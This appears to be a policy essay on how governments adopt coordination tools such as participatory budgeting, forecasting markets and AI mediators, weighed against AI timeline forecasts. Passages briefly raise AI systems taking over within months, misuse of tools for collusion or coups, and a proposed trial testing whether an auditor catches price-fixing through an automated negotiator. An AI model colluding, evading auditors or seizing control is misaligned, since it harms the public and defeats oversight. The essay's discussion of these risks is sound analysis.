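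McNulty's *Democracy From Above?* examines 17 developing countries whose national governments passed laws between 1985 and 2015 requiring local governments to involve residents in decisions. More people took part, and in some conditions local government became more effective and responsive. But the laws didn't reduce corruption, and they largely failed to bring in women and indigenous people. Results depended on whether elected officials paid for training and technical help, whether civil society was fairly well organised, and whether political parties were strong enough to limit the trading of favours for votes.

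In one Guatemalan district, eight small farmers met every week under such a law. After a deadly flood in 2010, they asked for better drainage and a health clinic. The mayor kept rejecting their lists of requests because the farmers didn't belong to his party.

Even central government agencies don't always follow binding rules. US agencies must report how they limit the risks of their high-impact AI systems. Brookings found that agencies left out some of the required information for more than 85% of the high-impact systems in use in 2025.

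Some mandates come after most of the adoption has happened. The number of Polish cities and towns with a participatory budget rose from 35 in 2014 to 320 in 2019, according to Notes from Poland's *Citizens' budgets are quietly transforming Poland's cities, towns and villages* (2025). The law requiring large cities to have one took effect only in 2019, when most of those cities already did. The law can't explain much of the spread, but it made the programmes harder to abandon. *Selected Legal and Economic Consequences of the COVID-19 Pandemic* explains that those cities must now hold a vote every year and carry out the winning projects. The typical Polish programme is modest. Sześciło, in *Participatory Budgeting in Poland*, studied nine municipalities and found that residents had a direct say over only a minor part of the budget, with no public debate about larger priorities.

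Mandates can also draw on local trials. Former mayors who had run participatory budgets in their towns promoted Peru's national law after they entered Congress. Their local experience probably helped to produce the law, but it reached the legislature because they won seats there.

### Sponsors who bring money and authority

A sponsor can find a budget for a tool, tell staff to use it and protect them if it goes wrong. One of the intelligence insiders thought that if a senior official appointed somebody to run the forecasts and funded the work, everyone else would see that it was more than a "pet project". Among federal technologists who had taken AI projects beyond the pilot stage, several told Brookings that it was important to have a supervisor who gave them room to experiment, and many said that White House directives had provided cover under both Joe Biden and Donald Trump.

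These accounts come mostly from people whose projects succeeded, so they can't show how many well-sponsored projects failed. Most Chilean municipalities didn't adopt participatory budgeting even with a president's support. A sponsor's help also tends to end when she leaves office, as vTaiwan's volunteers found.

It can be hard to tell whether a sponsor or a tool's track record led to adoption, because good results may have attracted the sponsor. New York's mayor backed a citywide participatory budget after seven years of votes in council districts. But the minister who asked for vTaiwan and the legislator who brought quadratic voting to Colorado both acted before anyone had shown that their tool worked in government.

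### Crises and policy windows

The best-known argument for waiting for a crisis comes from the economist Milton Friedman. In the 1982 preface to *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962), he wrote that only a crisis produces real change, and that when one occurs, "the actions that are taken depend on the ideas that are lying around". He saw his job as keeping alternatives available until politicians needed them.

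The political scientist John Kingdon described the process in more detail in 1984. *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (Signé, 2026) reviews his theory and its critics. Kingdon thought that the problems officials notice, the solutions experts work on and the political mood develop more or less separately, and that policy changes when all three come together in a brief *policy window*. In Taiwan in 2014, the problem was that the government had lost touch with young people, the solution was the online tools that g0v's volunteers could build, and the occupation of parliament supplied the political pressure.

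Policy windows are hard to rely on. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) say most close before anyone can use them. Signé cites research by Birkland which found that a disaster doesn't automatically open one. A disaster is more likely to do so if the public already cares about the subject, the cause is clear and organised groups are ready to press for change.

Later researchers divided Kingdon's window in two. In an *agenda window*, officials take up a problem and commit to acting on it. In a *decision window*, a coalition must agree on a measure and get it past everyone with a veto. vTaiwan passed through only the agenda window, because the bill that would have obliged the cabinet to respond never became law.

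Preparation matters because politicians' attention shifts much faster than policies can be designed. Cairney (2018), in *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs*, explains that a workable solution to a large problem can take years or decades to develop, so anyone who starts after the crisis begins is too late. Enough people also have to accept the solution, and winning their acceptance can take as long as making it work. He compares advocates in US national politics to surfers waiting for a big wave, whereas those in smaller systems, such as local government, can sometimes help to make the wave. A city may therefore be a better place to start than a national ministry, even if its decisions matter less.

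### In-house capacity and the AI adoption gap

An agency with its own engineers, flexible funding and well-kept data can judge, buy and run a new tool without depending on a vendor's advice. *The AI Adoption Gap* argues that the US government is short of all three. Much of its data is sensitive, spread across incompatible systems or still on paper, which makes AI harder to adopt than earlier technologies.

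Vaintrob expects the government to fall further behind. Companies that use AI well earn money and experience that make the next system easier to adopt. Accelerating progress would widen the gap even if the delay stayed the same. If AI capability doubled every year, from 1 to 2 to 4 to 8, an agency always one year behind would trail by 1, then 2, then 4.

She would begin with measures that make adoption both faster and safer:

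- **Talent:** pay technical staff more, hire them faster and train existing employees.
- **Procurement:** approve vetted products quickly, and let one agency's security approval count at another.
- **Data:** repair fragmented records and agree on common standards.

She would also build up the government's ability to test AI and help the agencies whose work matters most for advanced AI. These include the State Department, which could use AI in negotiations and to enforce treaties. She advises against loud campaigns for government AI in general because they could lead agencies to buy weak products. In case adoption stays slow, she wants independent auditors and institutions abroad that could do some of the government's work, as well as the emergency teams of experts. Those teams might still need security clearances, contracts and cooperation from existing staff, which are hard to arrange during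 a crisis.

Federal agencies have become more active since she wrote. Brookings counted 710 reported uses of AI in 2023 and more than 3,600 in 2025, although clearer reporting rules account for some of the increase. Nearly 60% of those with a known status were still pilots or not yet in use. Where agencies said who did the work, they had built about half of the undeployed projects entirely in-house, but only 28% of the fully deployed ones. Agencies may be doing more of the newer work themselves, or they may be able to build prototypes but need contractors to deploy them.

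Capacity can also disappear quickly. The government began a drive to hire AI specialists in late 2023, then cut its workforce in early 2025, when many recent recruits were still on probation and easy to dismiss. Even a well-staffed agency could face delays in using a consultation tool, because the Paperwork Reduction Act requires advance approval for some surveys of the public, and getting that approval can take six to nine months.

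More capacity wouldn't necessarily bring more coordination tools. In the OECD's survey, governments' use of AI grew much faster in internal processes than in policymaking, and an agency could assign all its new engineers to payroll or fraud detection. Capacity helps officials consult the public or use forecasts only if they already want to.

### Twelve cases compared

The table lists the main cases from the five tools. "Partly" under track record means the evidence was disputed, hard for outsiders to check, or based mostly on reputation and local experience. "No" under crisis means no crisis is known to have contributed.

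| Case | Prior track record | Sponsor | Mandate | Crisis | Institutional owner | Level reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US intelligence market, 2010–20 | Partly | No | No | No | Briefly | 2 |
| ACE forecasts, US, 2010–15 | Yes | No | No | No | No | None |
| Cosmic Bazaar, Britain, from 2020 | Yes | Not known | No | No | Yes | 3 |
| Porto Alegre, from 1989 | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | 5 |
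| Peru's budgeting law, 2003 | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | Varies | Varies |
| Poland's largest cities, from 2019 | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | Varies | 5 |
| New York's citywide budget, from 2018 | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | 3 |
| vTaiwan, 2015–18 | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | 2 |
| Polis in Austria's climate assembly, 2022 | Partly | No | No | No | No | 1 |
| Colorado's quadratic votes, 2019–23 | No | Yes | No | No | No | 2 |
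| Quadratic funding, from 2019 | Partly | No | No | No | No | None |
| Community Notes, from 2021 | Yes | No | No | No | No | None |

Twelve cases can disprove a general rule, but they can't show how much any factor helps. A track record isn't necessary for adoption, because Porto Alegre, vTaiwan and Colorado's legislators all started without one. It isn't sufficient either, because the ACE forecasts had one and intelligence analysts still didn't use them. Community Notes is a weaker counterexample because nobody is known to have asked a government to adopt it.

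Sponsors look important. All six cases with a known sponsor reached at least level 2, apart from Peru, where the level varies from place to place. But the table includes only cases that somebody wrote about. If a mayor wanted a tool and her staff quietly ignored it, there would probably be no record, so sponsors may look more effective than they are. Sponsors are also easier to identify after a tool has succeeded.

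Some of the columns are partly circular. Level 3 requires an institutional owner by definition, so the fact that Cosmic Bazaar and New York have owners is no evidence that owners cause adoption. The rows aren't independent either, since Poland and New York both followed a method that began in Porto Alegre. It is also uncertain whether Cosmic Bazaar had a strong sponsor. If it did, every case known to have reached level 3 or higher would have had one. If it didn't, it would be the best example of a tool that reached government mainly because of its results.

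### Does a track record work alone?

A track record probably contributes to adoption when another condition is also present. Research on policy change in general is consistent with this. *Kingdon's Multiple Streams Approach in new political contexts* (Shephard, Ellersiek and colleagues, 2021) found two combinations of conditions that led to policy change.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that agencies with a sponsor adopt a tool 30% of the time if it has no track record and 50% of the time if it has one. For agencies without a sponsor, the rates are 1% and 3%. A track record then adds 20 percentage points where there is a sponsor and 2 where there isn't. If one agency in ten has a sponsor, the average gain is 3.8 points. Finding a sponsor before running the trial would raise the gain to 20 points, about five times as much.

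Defenders of the track-record-first argument can accept all of this and still reply that a sponsor, or an official in a crisis, needs a proven tool to adopt. Cairney's account of timing supports them. An official in a crisis has little time to compare tools and will take the blame if her choice fails, so good evidence could decide which one she picks. Meta fits this description, since it used X's system when it dropped its fact-checkers. On this view, it is unfair to call a trial a failure just because no government adopted the tool within a few years, since the trial may have given officials a good option that they haven't needed yet.

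This is the strongest argument for building track records early, but it supports having a tool ready more than having evidence that it works. Taiwan's government turned to g0v after the protests because the volunteers were available and knew how to build what the minister wanted. Friedman was writing about ideas in books, which only had to be familiar and available. An official in a hurry may care most about whether the tool has security approval, a contract she can use and people who know how to run it. A trial inside an agency can produce all three, but a low-stakes trial elsewhere produces almost none of them.

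The reply is also hard to test, because its defenders can always say that the right crisis hasn't come. A fair test would be to take past crises in which a proven tool was available and count how often officials used it. The pandemic provides little evidence about crowd forecasting. Cosmic Bazaar opened and the American market closed in the pandemic's first year, but neither decision is known to have been related to the virus.

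Whether premise 6 holds therefore depends on who is making the effort. A small non-profit can run a trial, but it can't create a crisis or raise federal salaries, and it may have little chance of passing a law. Its best option may be a trial with an official who already controls the relevant decision. A legislator or a senior civil servant could probably achieve more by using her own authority.

### Entrenchment and misuse

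Fast adoption can leave a government stuck with a poor tool. McNulty thinks the participation laws she studied are extremely unlikely to go away, although their results have been disappointing. Coordination tools are especially likely to need changes after people start using them. During the pilot, Twitter replaced its first rule for choosing notes, and Gitcoin moved most of its rounds to a new formula after years of using the old one. If a legislature had written either original method into law, officials might still be using it.

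AI adds to the danger, and Vaintrob warns that whoever controls a government's AI systems could lock in how they behave. Brookings points to failures in the Netherlands and Australia that caused severe financial and psychological hardship, and the Dutch failure contributed to the fall of the government. A commenter on Vaintrob's essay wanted more discussion of such downsides, including the risk that governments become dependent on AI. Vaintrob responds to the general worry by arguing that delay is dangerous too, because an agency that adopts AI gradually has time to learn from small mistakes.

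A tool that works as intended can still do harm. Forethought worries that AI companies could use coordination tools to collude against everyone else, or that a small group could use them to plan a coup. Confidential tools carry the most risk. For example, software that introduces people with compatible aims needs to know what they really want. Companies and governments can use that information for surveillance if they can see it, but if nobody can see it, criminals can find partners unnoticed.

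Forethought still favours developing some of these tools, partly because it expects others to build them anyway, with less care. It also thinks the public could use them to organise against cartels and coups, and that some designs, such as open facilitation of group discussions, offer little scope for abuse. But it calls the balance of harms and benefits an open question.

These risks are a reason to run trials even if trials don't speed up adoption. Most trials recruit cooperative participants, who are unlikely to reveal how a tool could be abused. Organisers could instead pay some participants to fix prices through an automated negotiator and check whether an auditor notices. If the auditor misses the price-fixing, the organisers can change or abandon the design before any government depends on it. Such a trial still couldn't show what would happen if one company or faction had the tool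 years before everyone else.

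## Is there enough time before transformative AI?

Premise 5 of the track-record-first argument is that all the earlier steps happen before transformative AI arrives. Forecasts of its arrival range from 2027 to the second half of the century, so the same trial could be far too late or decades early.

### What the forecasts date

The shortest detailed timeline comes from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. It defines a superhuman AI researcher as AI that a company would rather rely on alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in November that AI will likely reach this level in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

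Lifland and colleagues relied mainly on a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that the AI company Anthropic is now making progress about twice as fast as in the past, though it would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI caused roughly 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues projected the trend in several ways, which gave dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. They published quickly and warned of possible modelling errors, but doubted that any would overturn the main conclusion.

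The same month, Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported that experts think superintelligent AI, which would outdo people at almost everything, may arrive as soon as 2027. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, which predates the METR report, put the chance that AI research and development will be fully automated by the end of 2028 at a bit below 30%.

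Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a much longer forecast. In April and May, its panel of experts forecast when most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence exists. The survey defined this as a commercial system that outperforms about nine in ten professionals at nearly all the desk work in every occupation, for at most five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance of agreement before 2100 and, if that happened, a 50% chance of agreement by 2050 and a 25% chance by 2039. Multiplying these gives overall chances of roughly 40% by 2050 and 20% by 2039.

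The same experts also forecast AI's effect on society, which is closer to the definition of transformative AI. On average, they gave a 35% chance that by 2040 AI would be at least as important as agriculture.

Panels like this have recently underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters had underestimated it most, while AI experts did somewhat better. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher did not expect AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics until about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. But most forecasters were right to expect little effect on economic growth and employment so far, so their mistakes about what AI can do don't necessarily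 mean that society will change sooner than they think.

Forecasts also change faster than governments do. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) moved one member's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines. The much larger change came less than three months later.

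The deadline for a coordination tool to be useful may differ from all of these dates. Mowshowitz distinguishes the arrival of a capability from the *point of no return*, after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. A tool could still help between the two. But Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause and then an international agreement before anyone builds a superhuman AI researcher. A tool for negotiating that agreement would have to be ready well before the date they forecast.

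### How long the five tools took

The adoption lag is the time from a tool's first trial to its routine use by governments (level 3 or higher on the adoption scale). The table uses the first government to reach each stage.

| Tool | First trial | First government use | Routine government use | Adoption lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction markets and forecasting polls | 1988 | 2010, United States | 2020–24, Britain | 32–36 years |
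| Participatory budgeting | None | 1989, Porto Alegre | By 1994, Porto Alegre | At most 5 years from first use |
| Polis | 2015 | 2015, Taiwan | 2023 at the earliest, Finland | At least 8 years |
| Quadratic voting | 2019 | 2019, Colorado | None certain | About 7 years so far |
| Quadratic funding | 2019 | None | None | About 7 years so far |
| Crowdsourced fact-checking | 2021 | None | None | Almost 6 years so far |

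Governments adopted participatory budgeting faster than the other tools, and they did so without a trial. Where a trial did come first, as in New York, seven years passed between the first district votes in 2011 and the charter change in 2018. The first citywide vote came five years after that.

These lags may overstate how long governments would take to adopt AI tools, because nobody was working to a deadline and for years US law mainly allowed only small research markets. They could also understate it, because they measure the time until the first government anywhere used the tool routinely. A tool for managing AI risks would need to reach particular governments, and the first to adopt it might be a small city with no say over AI.

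### A trial that starts in January 2027

Suppose a city wants to test an AI mediator for planning disputes. Its budget year starts in January, and departments must request money by the end of the previous June. The first schedule below allows six months for the trial, six for evaluation, twelve to reach the next budget and twelve for roll-out. The second assumes AI does as much of the work as it can. All the durations are illustrative.

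| Stage | Ordinary schedule | With AI's help |
|---|---|---|
| Trial | January–June 2027 | January–March 2027 |
| Evaluation | July–December 2027 | April 2027 |
| Wait for the next budget | January–December 2028 | May–December 2027 |
| Roll-out | January–December 2029 | January–June 2028 |
| Total | 36 months | 18 months |

On the ordinary schedule, the city begins using the tool routinely at the end of 2029. If the AI Futures Project is right, a superhuman AI researcher will arrive while the city is still running or evaluating the trial. If one arrives in 2028, the planning department will still be waiting for funding. If the expert panel is right, the city probably has years to spare.

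AI can set up the software, translate the questions, analyse the results and draft the evaluation much faster than people can. It can also write training materials and the code that connects the mediator to the city's old systems. But participants still need time to take part, and staff need time to learn to use the tool. Nobody can score a forecasting tool's predictions until the outcomes are known, and finding out whether a planning decision was good could take years.

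Faster software doesn't change the budget calendar. AI shortens the wait from twelve months to eight only because the results arrive before the June deadline. If the evaluation slipped from April to July, the planning department would get its money a year later, in January 2029.

Elections and laws also add delays. vTaiwan had no sponsor for five months after the government changed in 2016, and US agencies can wait six to nine months for permission to survey the public. AI can fill in the forms but can't grant the permission.

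An official who already controls the money can avoid the wait. The trial, evaluation and roll-out would then take ten months with AI's help, and the tool would be in routine use by the end of October 2027. This is the only version of the schedule that finishes in 2027.

### How quickly the odds fall

Each stage takes time and can also fail. The next table compares an outside group that tests an unfamiliar tool with an official who tests one in her own office, for work the office already does. The percentages are invented, and each is the chance that a stage succeeds if the earlier ones did.

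| Stage | Outside group | Official with her own budget |
|---|---|---|
| The trial finishes with a good result | 70% | 70% |
| The right officials believe the result | 60% | 90% |
| They decide to pay for the tool | 20% | 70% |
| Roll-out leads to routine use | 60% | 80% |
| All four | 5% | 35% |

The first row may be too optimistic, since about a quarter of the US letter trials never finished. The third row is loosely based on how often those cities kept new messages and how often they kept changes to existing ones.

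In a chain like this, the least likely stage offers the most room for improvement. If the outside group could guarantee a successful trial, its overall chance of success would rise from 5% to only 7%. If it could raise the chance of funding from 20% to 40%, its overall chance would double to 10%.

The deadline lowers the totals further. Suppose someone with short timelines sees a 60% chance of reaching the end of October 2027 without transformative AI, and a 20% chance of reaching the end of 2029. The official, on the ten-month schedule, then has a 21% chance of succeeding in time, and the outside group, on the ordinary schedule, has a 1% chance. For someone with long timelines who sees a 95% chance of reaching the end of 2029, the outside group's chance is still just under 5%, so on these figures who runs the trial matters more than which forecast is right.

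Multiplying is also only valid if the deadline is independent of the other stages, and it may not be. Officials who see AI keep improving might be more willing to pay for coordination tools, or they might be too busy with AI's other effects to consider them.

### Four ways to save time

Britain's Cosmic Bazaar has already been running since 2020, and the British government tested Consult, software that sorts consultation replies, in 2025. A tool with good results by January 2027 could skip the first year of the ordinary schedule and reach routine use at the end of 2028. This head start helps most when the tool is easy to apply to new subjects. Cosmic Bazaar's organisers can put questions about AI to their existing forecasters. But sorting comments on cosmetic procedures is very different from helping two governments negotiate limits on AI, and officials would probably want a new trial before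 using Consult for that.

Adoption by a few key offices may also be enough. Most decisions about advanced AI will involve a small number of companies and government departments, so it may not matter how long the average city takes to adopt a tool. If five offices could each make good use of a forecasting tool, and each had an independent 10% chance of adopting it, the chance that at least one would is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. Negotiation and monitoring tools don't have this advantage because both sides have to accept them. If each side had an independent 10% chance of accepting, the chance that both would is 1%. The offices that matter most for AI may also be among the hardest to get tools into, as the intelligence market's history suggests.

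In a crisis, a government might take up a tool within weeks if the tool is ready when a policy window opens. The tool would then need only the first two stages of the schedule, plus a contract and security approval arranged in advance. With AI's help, those two stages could be finished by the end of April 2027. A single use is only level 1 on the adoption scale and would not satisfy premise 4, but it might be enough if it helps to settle an agreement on AI.

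None of the five tools has moved quite that fast. vTaiwan's volunteers opened a discussion within about two months of the minister's request, and Taiwan's 2024 assembly on fraudulent advertising took place about four months before a law. Waiting for a crisis is also risky, because no one can be sure when it will come. Mowshowitz reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months. If he is right, the first crisis serious enough to change officials' habits might come too late for them to use the tool.

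A slowdown, which companies could agree to or governments could impose, would lengthen the time available. A two-year delay would move a superhuman AI researcher from, say, mid-2027 to mid-2029. The ordinary schedule would still finish six months after that, but the 18-month one would finish a year before it. However, supporters of coordination tools want them partly to make a slowdown possible, so they can't count on extra time that depends on the tools already being in use. The argument does work if ordinary diplomacy produces a first, short pause and the tools then help governments extend it.

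### When a small speed-up matters

Forethought suggests preparing key institutions to adopt important tools quickly once the technology is good enough, because even a few months can matter during rapid progress. On this view, cutting the wait for a budget from twelve months to eight is worthwhile even if most trials fail, provided the tool's benefits would be large enough.

A lead can also disappear. According to Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), companies may already be making the most promising tools, or may invest less in a tool once a charity is paying for it. Automation may soon make the same work very cheap to repeat, and new systems may make it useless, as deep learning did with earlier translation software. Forethought thinks an early investment can still be worthwhile if it arrives at a crucial time or makes later progress easier. It recommends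 choosing tools that companies neglect and work that AI will be slow to automate, including work that needs human input.

That favours spending effort on people and permissions in a government trial. By 2028, a better model could probably rebuild the city's AI mediator in a few days, but it could not quickly supply an official's confidence in the tool, a signed contract or a year of staff experience.

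Even the track record may go out of date. A mediator tested in early 2027 would probably run on a newer model by roll-out, and officials could reasonably ask whether the old results still applied. The organisers could prepare by keeping a set of past disputes and testing every new model on them. Forethought likewise prefers general investments, such as well-chosen datasets, to improvements that work with only one model.

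Speeding up the tools could in principle also bring transformative AI closer. Forethought expects any such effect to be very small for negotiation tools, because they are peripheral to core AI research. The tools might attract more investment to AI, but they might also draw talented people away from other AI work.

On the ordinary schedule, starting a trial in January 2027 rather than January 2029 makes the difference only if transformative AI arrives in 2030 or 2031. The earlier trial leads to routine use at the end of 2029 and the later one at the end of 2031, so both are too late if transformative AI arrives before 2030 and in time if it arrives after 2031. The earlier start matters for a wider range of arrival dates if first attempts usually fail, because it leaves time for another attempt.

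Mowshowitz thinks a plan is bad if it needs more time than the shortest forecasts allow, or if it has no fallback when 2027 passes without superintelligence. A group with two tools could prepare one with an official who can use it in 2027 and test the other more slowly in case there is more time.
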